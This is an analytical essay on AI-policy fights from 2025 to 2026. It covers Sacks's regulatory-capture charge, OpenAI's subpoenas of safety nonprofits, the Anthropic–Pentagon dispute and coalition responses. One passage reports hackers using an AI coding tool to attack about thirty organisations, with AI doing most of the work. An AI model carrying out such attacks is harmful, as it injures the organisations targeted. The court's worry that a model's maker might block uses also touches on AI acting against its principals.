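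Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had worked. In China, 83% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, and if the donors' warnings had moved American opinion, one would expect Americans to worry mainly about catastrophic risks, as the donors do. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry instead about cheating, bias and job losses. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) cites a study in which voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophic risks.

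The November accusation is also hard to reconcile with the October one. If a handful of philanthropists built the movement from the top down, Anthropic can hardly be "principally responsible" for the laws the movement campaigns for. The donors' investments could connect the two accusations, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. That argument is more serious than the one based on the size of the donations, and it should be tested separately.

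### Wiener the accomplice, Murphy the dupe

Legislators came under suspicion too. When Scott Wiener publicly defended Anthropic, Sacks cited the defence as proof that Wiener and the company were working together. This is guilt by association, because it discredits a person or a bill for a link to Anthropic instead of addressing what the person argues or the bill says.

Sacks was right that Anthropic and Wiener worked together, but Anthropic supported Wiener's bill publicly, and legislators work with companies this way on all sorts of bills. Working together doesn't amount to capture, and Anthropic's efforts to weaken Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, make him an unlikely accomplice.

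An attack on the motives of SB 53's main corporate backer was also an attack on the bill, so even an innocent author would have offered a defence. That makes the defence poor evidence of a conspiracy. By Sacks's reasoning, a legislator had no way to rebut the charge, since answering it counted as confirmation and ignoring it left it unanswered.

A month later, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, faced the same accusation although he had not defended Anthropic. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It said that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Murphy reacted on X, writing that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. *‘Wake the F Up. This Is Going to Destroy Us’* (Reed, 2025) dates his post to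 the day of the announcement.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He added that these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Murphy is not known to have replied publicly.

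The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* covered this remark alongside Sacks's charge. The remark came after the charge but probably didn't result from it, because LeCun had accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture as early as October 2023.

By saying Murphy was being "played", LeCun cast him as a dupe, whereas Sacks had cast Wiener as an accomplice. Murphy was an unlikely dupe for Anthropic. In a June essay, he had called the claim that regulation would cost America the AI race with China a "fraud", as Axios (2025) reported. He had also dismissed "any talk about ethical or moral AI" as "whitewash", according to Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, and few companies talk about ethical AI more than Anthropic does. His response to the hacking report repeated what he already thought.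 LeCun's criticism did not deter him. Murphy later introduced a bill with Senator Brian Schatz to reverse Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to the Office of Senator Chris Murphy.

LeCun had a stronger case about the study. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic hadn't published a single "indicator of compromise", the kind of technical trace that lets other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Outsiders had to take much of the story on trust. Politicians still used the unverified report as an argument against preemption within days, which is what a capture strategy might look like in practice. Murphy's fellow senator from Connecticut, Richard Blumenthal, said Anthropic's disclosure was "enough warning" that a moratorium on state laws was a terrible idea, as quoted in *AI #143*, a later instalment of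 thezvi's commentary.

It would have been an odd way to attack open models, however, because the hackers had used Anthropic's own closed and monitored product. The incident supports a case against open models only if they will soon be just as capable. thezvi did argue this, expecting them to reach Claude's level of that time during 2026, but neither senator mentioned open models in the posts he quotes. If having an interest is enough to discredit an argument, LeCun's is discredited too, because he worked for a company that had released its models openly and had lobbied for the moratorium.

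### The OpenAI subpoenas

That autumn, subpoenas from OpenAI were a more pressing problem than Sacks for several of the nonprofits. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing it over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI suspected that he was also behind other critics of the plan, and in August it began sending them subpoenas demanding documents. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven recipients by mid-October, including Encode, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

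Encode had three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces the nine requests OpenAI made. Several concern Musk or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. In others, OpenAI went much further, requesting the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates, and "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53", a bill the legislature was still debating.

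The Midas Project was even smaller. Tyler Johnston, its founder and only employee, told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, and that if Musk was funding it, he was being "very thrifty". OpenAI asked the group for all its funding sources and everything it had on OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner organisation he had spoken to about the restructuring.

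Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as routine. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Kwon said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down, and that OpenAI had commented on SB 53 but not opposed it.

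Michael Page, a former litigator, disputed most of this. He had worked at OpenAI and then campaigned against the restructuring alongside several of the recipients, so he wasn't neutral. He said that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit and that its brief included information about who had funded it. He also said that The Midas Project and at least two other recipients had filed no brief. According to Page, the recipients he knew of had one thing in common, which was that they had criticised the restructuring.

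Page's argument is more convincing, at least about SB 53. OpenAI could have found out whether Musk was paying Encode without reading Encode's correspondence about a transparency law. Kwon himself said OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on the bill as well as on the lawsuit. The journalist Timothy Lee offered a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. That might explain the wording of the subpoenas, but it doesn't explain why Kwon later defended that wording.

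Refusing to comply was costly too. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved the group thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between Musk and OpenAI. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would have a "chilling" effect and that fighting them in court would be as expensive as answering them.

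Calvin waited to tell the full story until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. He published it on X on 10 October. Goldman (2025) reported it the same day in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture four days later.

Within one week, Sacks and OpenAI had offered different explanations for much the same activism. Sacks said Anthropic was behind the state bills. OpenAI asked about Musk and Meta, and none of its nine requests to Encode mentions Anthropic, although the list of funders would have shown any money from Anthropic. Musk was supporting Sacks in his argument with Reid Hoffman at the time. Sacks and OpenAI can't both have been right about who was mainly in charge, and neither produced evidence of a payment.

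### Why the nonprofits asked for anonymity

Zeff's article came out on 17 October, three days after Sacks's post. Many of the nonprofit leaders he had contacted over the previous week would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. This is the clearest sign that the coalition became more cautious that month, though Sacks's post may not have been the cause.

Zeff writes that the actions of Sacks and OpenAI together had scared several advocates, but he doesn't say which leader feared which of them. Calvin's account had been circulating for most of the week in which Zeff was making his calls. OpenAI had already sent people to these groups' doors, demanded their donor lists and left one of them unable to buy insurance. Sacks had not named any nonprofit in his post or threatened anyone.

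Nonprofits would still have had reason to fear Sacks. A White House adviser has more ways to hurt a small charity than a company does, and Krishnan's post showed that the administration's hostility extended beyond Anthropic.

The best way to separate the two causes, OpenAI's subpoenas and Sacks's post, would be to look at groups that OpenAI had not subpoenaed. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads one of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff on the record that OpenAI sent the subpoenas "to silence critics, to intimidate them". He said only that Sacks was probably worried about the movement's growth. One person's view can't settle the matter. In 2026, the Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were still uneasy about OpenAI.

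The caution is a documented response to both events. Nobody can say how much of it Sacks caused, though OpenAI probably caused more. The caution had limits, since the leaders who asked for anonymity still talked to a reporter.

### What a shared bill or a shared donor proves

Sacks and OpenAI both saw a group on the same side as a rich company or person and suspected that the group was acting on that company's or person's behalf. How much a shared position supports this suspicion depends on how often independent groups would take the same position anyway.

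When a safety nonprofit with no Anthropic funding supports SB 53, as Anthropic did, its support is almost no evidence that it secretly works for the company, because an independent safety group would probably have supported the bill too. As an illustration, if the initial chance that the nonprofit is a front group is 5%, and a front group would certainly back the bill while an independent group would back it 90% of the time, then learning of its support raises that chance to about 5.5%.

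The Midas Project is probably the closest real example, since it supported SB 53 and has no known funding from Anthropic. It spent much of its time criticising OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival, which may well have helped Anthropic. But criticism of one company usually helps its competitors, so that benefit is not evidence of the group's motive.

A group whose donors own shares in Anthropic is a harder case, because those donors gain when the company does well and the group may hesitate to criticize it. Tallinn's link to the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, raises this concern. It is fair to ask such a group to disclose the connection.

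The connection still has an innocent explanation. A rich person who is frightened of AI might invest in the lab he considers most careful and also fund campaigns for safety laws, without meaning his donations to help his shares. As Adelstein replied to Sacks, the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious is no reason to dismiss it.

Only cases where the cause conflicts with the shareholders' financial interest can distinguish the two explanations. SB 53 is not such a case, because Anthropic supported it. The institute's 2023 letter is a better test, because it called for a pause in training the most powerful models, which is Anthropic's main business. It isn't conclusive, though, because OpenAI was ahead at the time and a pause of a few months might have helped its competitors catch up. Stronger evidence would be a group that criticises Anthropic by name, or campaigns for rules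 the company opposes, while taking money from Anthropic's shareholders.

Even a group that passed this test could be influenced by its donors, because donors decide which organisations survive and staff can learn what not to say without anyone telling them. Sacks accused the movement of being too hard on AI, but he did not ask whether money from Anthropic's investors had made it softer on Anthropic.

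## Who defended Anthropic, and what they defended

The people who answered Sacks in October 2025 defended different things. Some said that Anthropic's leaders believed their own warnings. Others defended the company's record on legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, defended the safety movement rather than the company. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the others, though all of them can sound like support for Anthropic.

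### Vouching for Clark

Several replies were only about Jack Clark, whose essay Sacks had attacked. In one that thezvi collected, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark was "simply being sincere". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called Clark's sincerity obvious. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who found some merit in Krishnan's criticisms, said nobody would publish something that sounds so "batshit to normies" without believing it.

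Roon's defense carries some weight because his employer, OpenAI, would gain if customers and legislators stopped trusting Anthropic. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is good but weaker than it first appears, because Clark first gave the speech at The Curve, where thezvi says the reaction was universally positive. Clark took a risk by calling AI a mysterious creature only when he published the speech for a wider audience.

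These replies are documented responses to the charge, since they answer Sacks's post directly, but they give Anthropic little support. Someone who thinks the company is reckless to build these systems at all can still agree that Clark means what he says, as Liron Shapira did. Defending his sincerity also doesn't answer the argument Sacks made the following March, that rules can shield large companies whatever their supporters believe.

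### Vouching for the company's record

Defending Anthropic's conduct is a bigger commitment, because the speaker has to stand behind the company's choices. Scott Wiener, the investor Reid Hoffman and thezvi all did so, for different reasons.

Wiener had a political interest, because SB 53 was his bill and the charge cast doubt on it.

Hoffman is the only one of these defenders with a known stake in Anthropic. He is a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that he said had invested in the company. Nolan reports that he called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said it was deploying AI thoughtfully and safely. He said the same of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and contrasted them with labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", presumably a dig at Elon Musk's xAI. In the remarks Nolan quotes, he didn't discuss SB 53 or who would pay for it. His defence is very weak evidence about regulatory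 capture, because he had a financial interest in the company and gave no facts that anyone could check.

thezvi's defence was the most detailed, and also the least flattering. He wrote that Anthropic had only ever supported light rules aimed at the largest labs, and that Clark's friendly reply to Sacks was how the company had always behaved. He also called it "deeply disappointing to those seeking to pass bills", and thought it had handled the White House badly, sometimes annoying officials for no gain in policy and sometimes holding back for no gain in goodwill.

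The best evidence against Sacks's charge was that Anthropic had asked California to weaken SB 1047, had never endorsed it, and had stayed out of nearly every other state bill. Nonprofit campaigners who had worked on those bills could rebut the claim that Anthropic ran their movement only by describing how little it had helped them. That awkward position may be one reason so few of them defended the company's record.

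### Defending the movement alone

Steinhauser was an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement, according to the encyclopedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*, so he was hard to describe as a Democratic operative. He responded to the charge by telling Zeff that Sacks was probably worried about the AI safety movement's growth, but he said nothing in Anthropic's favour.

Answering this way makes sense because Steinhauser's group had opposed the moratorium for its own reasons, which would hold even if someone proved that Anthropic's leaders had been plotting. But guessing at Sacks's motives doesn't answer his claim that Anthropic was behind the state bills. The sponsors of SB 53 could have answered it better by pointing out that they had been campaigning for the bill long before Anthropic endorsed it.

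### Amodei's appeal to the administration

Amodei opened his statement of 21 October by agreeing with Vice President JD Vance's recent comment that the country should maximise the uses of AI that help people, such as curing diseases, and minimise the harmful ones. He closed by citing Vance's remark that AI would probably be both good and bad, which he said "perfectly captures our view".

Almost anyone could agree with that, including Sacks, so it shows little about policy. But it made political sense, because Sacks had called Anthropic a foe of the Trump administration and Amodei replied by siding with the vice president.

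Amodei then listed other points of agreement. Anthropic was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1 and had praised Trump's AI Action Plan. He had attended an energy summit with the president, and former Trump officials sat on the company's advisory council. He reduced the fight over the moratorium to a respectful disagreement about "a single proposed amendment". He did push back on chip exports, saying that selling advanced chips to China was a greater danger to American leadership than any state law, and he cited two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who took the same view.

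Amodei said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that it worked with tens of thousands of them, and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This is a fair answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to hurt startups in general, but not to the charge of regulatory capture, which is about competitors. A company seeking capture would still want plenty of customers, such as startups that build legal tools on Claude, but few rivals that train their own frontier models. To answer the charge about rivals, Amodei had to rely on SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, which 404 Media counted among the more substantive parts of his statement.

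Probably none of this helped the groups that were fighting the administration over preemption. Amodei wrote that one federal standard would be better than a "patchwork" of state laws, the same word Sacks used. Amodei also made the allies' argument that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. But a campaigner trying to persuade a senator that the White House was wrong about state laws gained little from a statement that Anthropic and the White House "want the same thing".

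The statement's friendly tone could have helped with Republicans, because a nonprofit could tell a Republican office that the main corporate backer of SB 53 also admired the president's AI plan. There is no record of one doing so. The statement didn't win much from the White House either. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which Steinhauser's group opposed, and two months later the government tried to cut Anthropic off altogether. Relations might have broken down sooner without the statement, but it's hard to find anything the allies gained from it.

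### "Do not take the bait"

thezvi had advice for everyone else who was angry with Sacks, which was "Do not take the bait." Polls showed almost no difference between Republican and Democratic voters on AI, and many Republicans in Congress were worried about it. thezvi thought Sacks wanted to change this through negative polarisation, in which people adopt a view because their opponents hold the opposite one. If Democrats rushed to Anthropic's side, Republicans would have a reason to distrust AI safety that had nothing to do with AI.

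He told readers to keep working with reasonable people they disagreed with, and not to behave badly and then blame Sacks for provoking them. He gave the same advice to people who think AI is a normal technology.

Sacks turned Wiener's defence of Anthropic against both Wiener and the company. When Hoffman, a Democratic donor, defended Anthropic, Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and the argument was soon about Hoffman's politics and "Woke AI" instead of a transparency law.

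Still, the dispute would probably have become partisan even if Democrats had stayed silent. Sacks had accused Anthropic of being hostile to Trump before he replied to Hoffman, and he could have kept doing so. There is also no sign that his use of Wiener's defence changed anyone's vote, and Newsom had signed SB 53 two weeks before the charge.

thezvi didn't follow his own advice very closely. In the same post he labelled Sacks's words "lying and fearmongering in an ongoing attempt at regulatory capture". He might say that correcting a falsehood is different from starting a partisan fight, and in principle it is. I doubt many of Sacks's supporters would have noticed the difference.

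Who defends Anthropic probably matters more than whether anyone does. Hammond works at a right-leaning think tank, and Sacks is not known to have cited his reply as proof of anything. The reply was only one short remark, which Sacks could easily ignore, but the groups that backed Anthropic in 2026 made much more use of conservatives and former officers.

### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused two uses.

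The first was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine those records into a full picture of anyone's life. The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He said today's AI was too unreliable for them, but he didn't rule them out permanently.

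Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on 27 February to give way, according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). When it refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government had traditionally kept that label for foreign companies it suspected of espionage. The label bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

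Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a California judge blocked the government's measures in March and found in August that the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation. In Washington, where the case concerned a different rule, an appeals court sided with the Pentagon 2–1 in September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

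### Who took Anthropic's side in 2026

Among the safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation supported Anthropic most plainly. Rocco's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the group's vice president of policy, Morgan Plummer, said Congress had designed the supply-chain risk powers to keep out foreign adversaries, "not to punish American companies for building safeguards into their technology".

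Plummer and ARI's president, Brad Carson, also signed a letter to the leaders of the Armed Services Committees, which appears in FAI's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). Its 35 signatories included:

- Hammond, who had vouched for Clark in October
- Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, and several retired admirals and generals
- Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman
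- two leaders of R Street, the free-market think tank
- the head of the American Federation of Teachers
- John O'Farrell, a former general partner at a16z, the firm whose co-founder had popularised the "bootleggers" argument about AI

They argued that the designation raised First Amendment concerns, and that it would make every company fear government contracts and weaken the country against China. They also asked Congress to write its own rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

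Steinhauser's Alliance had written to Congress before the deadline with the government watchdog Common Cause and the libertarian student group Young Americans for Liberty, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). They wanted committees to summon Hegseth and obtain documents from four AI companies, including Anthropic. The groups supported the limits Anthropic had set but argued that guarding Americans' constitutional rights was "Congress's job" and shouldn't fall to a company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, who chairs the institute, similarly commended both Anthropic and OpenAI but said that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

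Encode, The Midas Project, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI signed neither letter. They may have commented elsewhere, and a missing signature is weak evidence of anything.

The civil liberties groups mostly made free speech arguments. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Washington court about the dangers of forcing AI companies to let the government use their tools for mass surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Cato Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression filed a joint brief in California. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they argued Anthropic's choices about what Claude produces are a form of expression, so the government can't compel it to change them. The California judge took a similar view in March, writing in a passage EFF quotes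 that punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other rights groups backed neither side. They accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of jointly committing war crimes, because the military was already using Claude to help choose targets in the war with Iran.

Many of Anthropic's business supporters had money at stake. Microsoft, an Anthropic partner and large government contractor, asked the court to pause the designation. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, both major backers of Anthropic, expressed concern in a letter that didn't name the company (Reuters, *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, 2026). TechNet, another trade group, joined a brief about the harm to the technology sector. It had run adverts against a California AI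 bill the year before, so it is unlikely to have backed Anthropic because it favored AI regulation.

### Democrats and Republicans

In Congress, support divided largely by party. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, made the case in Republican terms. He said the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic weakened free enterprise, and he compared the administration's methods to Xi Jinping's (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). Mark Kelly called the Pentagon's demands unconstitutional, and Gary Peters said the government was trying to break a contract it had signed. Edward Markey wanted Congress to reverse the designation (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Markey Demands Immediate Congressional Action to Reverse DOD Designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

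Representative Valerie Foushee criticised both sides. Her office's *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026) objects to the Pentagon's pressure, but also calls reports that Anthropic was retreating from its safety commitments "deeply troubling".

Among Republicans, Senator Thom Tillis came closest to supporting Anthropic. He called the public fight "sophomoric" and said Congress should have a say if a tool could enable mass surveillance, but he was criticising the Pentagon's behaviour more than defending Anthropic. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said there were "other sources" if Anthropic wouldn't cooperate, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

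NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry* found others avoiding the question. Representative Brian Mast said he wanted every American AI company, including Anthropic, "in our toolbox". Senator Mike Rounds said he hadn't yet had a full briefing. Sacks had earlier described Anthropic as a foe of Trump, which may have made them more careful, but a simpler explanation is that the president himself had now turned against the company.

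### Why so many more people spoke up

In October a handful of people defended Anthropic, mostly in posts on X. By March it had formal letters, court briefs and statements from senators. The later support was a response to the Pentagon's ultimatum and the punishment that followed, not to Sacks's charge, and the letters and briefs were about Hegseth's decision.

Defending Anthropic against Sacks also meant vouching for the company's motives, or for a legislative record that many campaigners disliked, whereas an organisation could oppose the designation just by believing that the government shouldn't punish a company this way. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the Pentagon was entitled to refuse a supplier that set conditions, but *Anthropic and the DoW*, another of thezvi's posts, quotes him calling the attempt to destroy Anthropic's business "a dire mistake". FAI's own *Amicus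 Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang and Roland, 2026) rested on the wording of the procurement law.

The supporters also had more to lose from the blacklisting than from Sacks's post, which threatened nobody's contracts. A government that can blacklist Anthropic can do the same to any other contractor, which is why trade groups with no interest in AI safety joined in.

Four months after the regulatory-capture charge, ARI defended Anthropic by name before Republican-led committees, and the Future of Life Institute praised the company. The charge hadn't stopped these groups from supporting Anthropic publicly, but their support in 2026 doesn't show that they would have defended it against the charge itself.

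Suspicion about Anthropic's motives outlasted the dispute, too. The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* quotes the journalist Jack Poulson, who suspected the quarrel was a marketing strategy to please liberals in Silicon Valley. He noted that it had reportedly helped Claude overtake ChatGPT in app downloads. Anthropic gained customers, but it also risked a $200 million contract and the business of other defence contractors, which is a lot to risk for publicity.

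Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon probably did more for the safety groups' agenda than Amodei's conciliation in October. Senator Mark Warner said the episode showed the need for "strong, binding AI governance mechanisms" in national security, and Elissa Slotkin blamed Congress for never setting limits on AI in weapons. Such limits would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because rivals could no longer win contracts by accepting the uses it had refused. Sacks could have called that regulatory capture too. The Alliance and the Future of Life Institute still wanted the limits, so that the public's protection would no longer depend on Anthropic's decisions.

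## Which groups kept their distance, and the case for doing so

Of the seven organisations in the coalition, only the Alliance for Secure AI seems to have answered Sacks in October 2025, and its answer, given by Steinhauser, left out Anthropic. Some groups may have moved away from the company because of what Sacks said, but only that would be an effect of the charge. Some may simply have said nothing, others may have declared their independence from AI companies in general, and some had been criticising Anthropic since long before Sacks did.

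There is no public evidence that any of the seven groups did that between October 2025 and September 2026. One of them may have done it privately, but most of the visible distance has another explanation.

### Groups that said nothing

Encode, The Midas Project, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have no known public statement about the charge.

ARI probably wasn't avoiding Anthropic, since its president, Brad Carson, went on to co-found a group that accepted the company's money. He and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart started Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, in November 2025, a month after the charge. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and, by Anthropic's account, another $20 million in July. Amodei personally gave $1 million in May to one of the group's super PACs,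 which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

The other groups' silence is harder to interpret. CAIS doesn't always comment even on its own projects. It set up a campaign called Humans First and lent it money, but did not respond to questions about it for Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The Midas Project had one employee and was dealing with a subpoena. Encode had also been subpoenaed, and it had just won passage of SB 53 with Anthropic's support, so it had no obvious reason to quarrel with the company.

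### Independence from the whole industry

Encode states on its website that it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or "executives at top AI companies". This would be a good answer to Sacks, but Encode doesn't say when it adopted the rule. If anyone prompted Encode to publish it, OpenAI is more likely than Sacks, because OpenAI had demanded a list of Encode's donors two months before he posted.

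The rule also covers executives but not investors. Encode lists the Future of Life Institute (FLI), co-founded by the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, among its donors. Someone determined to connect Encode to Anthropic can still do so through FLI and Tallinn, but that indirect link proves very little.

FLI kept its distance in a different way, by inviting no one from the AI industry to a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans. About 90 people came to agree on principles for AI, including church leaders, union officials, Bernie Sanders's former backers and Trump supporters. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, quotes FLI's Emilia Javorsky calling the exclusion "a very deliberate design choice". Javorsky had noticed that companies dominated the discussion at earlier conferences because of their size and money. FLI's first set of AI principles,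 in 2017, had industry signatories, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis.

The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published that March. Encode, the Alliance, FLI and PauseAI signed it. Under the heading "No Regulatory Capture", it demands that AI companies have no "undue influence over rules that govern them". Sacks may have helped popularize the phrase, but the signatories had plenty of other reasons to use it, including the money technology firms were putting into the midterm elections. The declaration doesn't name Anthropic or any other company. It also calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public supports it.

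FLI clearly wasn't singling out Anthropic, since Max Tegmark, who sent the invitations, praised the company's stand against the Pentagon at about the same time.

### Critics who were there before Sacks

On 1 September 2025, six weeks before the charge, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) describes the chalkboard beside him, which read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!"

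PauseAI's objection is much the same. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US put it most fiercely in her 2026 essay *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato's line about Carthage). She argues that all the frontier labs are doing wrong by trying to build superintelligence without the public's consent, and that Anthropic does extra harm by seeming to be the good one. In her view, people who think one lab is acting responsibly find it harder to oppose the industry as a whole, which delays regulation.

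Elmore also argues against going after worse companies first. If campaigners brought down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic would be the only lab left and would win the race because of their work. This is a good argument for a group that wants to stop AI development, but it is weaker for one that wants a transparency law, because the law would apply to Anthropic regardless of who had endorsed it.

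According to Elmore, Anthropic's lobbyists mostly ask for the same things in private as other companies' lobbyists. She also says she was told the company couldn't agree even to a conditional pause, because that would be "anti-competitive". Outsiders can't check either claim. She is right that Anthropic never formally supported SB 1047, but she doesn't discuss SB 53, which it formally supported.

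Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, has made a more detailed case. He says Anthropic worked to weaken rules in the European Union, California and New York. He says it opposed, among other things, independent regulators, whistleblower protections and enforcement before any harm has happened. He also says its representatives argued against making "responsible scaling policies" compulsory. These are voluntary plans in which a lab promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Samin heard about one conversation in which they argued this from someone he won't identify.

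A reasonable defence on that last point is that a company might support a law requiring every lab to have a safety plan while opposing one that writes a single year's ideas about safety into statute. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is a law of the first kind and also protects whistleblowers. Samin's account therefore fits Anthropic's conduct in 2024 better than its conduct in September 2025, unless one thinks the company only backs bills once they are mild enough.

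Elmore and Samin say Anthropic gets in the way of strong AI laws. They couldn't have taken this complaint from Sacks, because he made the opposite one, that Anthropic was getting too many AI laws passed. Most of the events they cite happened before October 2025, and Elmore's essay doesn't mention Sacks. Their complaint was already old when a version of it appeared in the MisAnthropic Statement in 2026.

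Some criticism after the charge had a different cause. Early in 2026, a change in Anthropic's safety policy led Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, to accuse the company of dropping its "veneer of safety". She said the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms.

### Leicht's case against Anthropic the campaigner

The best argument for keeping some distance from Anthropic doesn't assume that anyone there is dishonest. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, addressed it to the company in late 2025 in *Anthropic Against Itself*. He rejects the idea that Anthropic has a fear-mongering strategy and thinks well-meaning people made each of the decisions its critics attacked.

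1. Anthropic has to remain a frontier developer, because otherwise nobody will listen to it.
2. Being a developer gives it evidence that outsiders lack, such as how people use AI at work and how hackers misuse it. If AI nearly caused a disaster, Anthropic would be one of the few organisations that could say so and be believed, partly because a company that sells AI has a reason not to cry wolf.
3. Anthropic also campaigns for particular laws, and it has stayed further from the Trump administration than its competitors have. Leicht counts these as two separate roles, which makes four in all.
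4. Many opponents of those laws don't believe that the dangers are real. When the evidence of danger comes from a company that wants the laws, they discount it, whether or not the company has exaggerated anything.
5. Plenty of people can campaign for AI laws, but hardly anyone else can supply this evidence.

He tentatively concludes that Anthropic should do less politics and protect its reputation as a source of facts. He also sees a trap in the fourth step, because if sceptics discount what Anthropic publishes, the company has an incentive to compensate by publishing something more alarming, which they will also discount.

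The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is only partly right. LeCun did dismiss Anthropic's hacking report, but he distrusted the company before SB 1047 existed. Selling AI was enough to make Anthropic suspect. Publishing the technical traces that a security consultant had asked for would probably have helped the report's credibility more than staying out of California's legislative debates.

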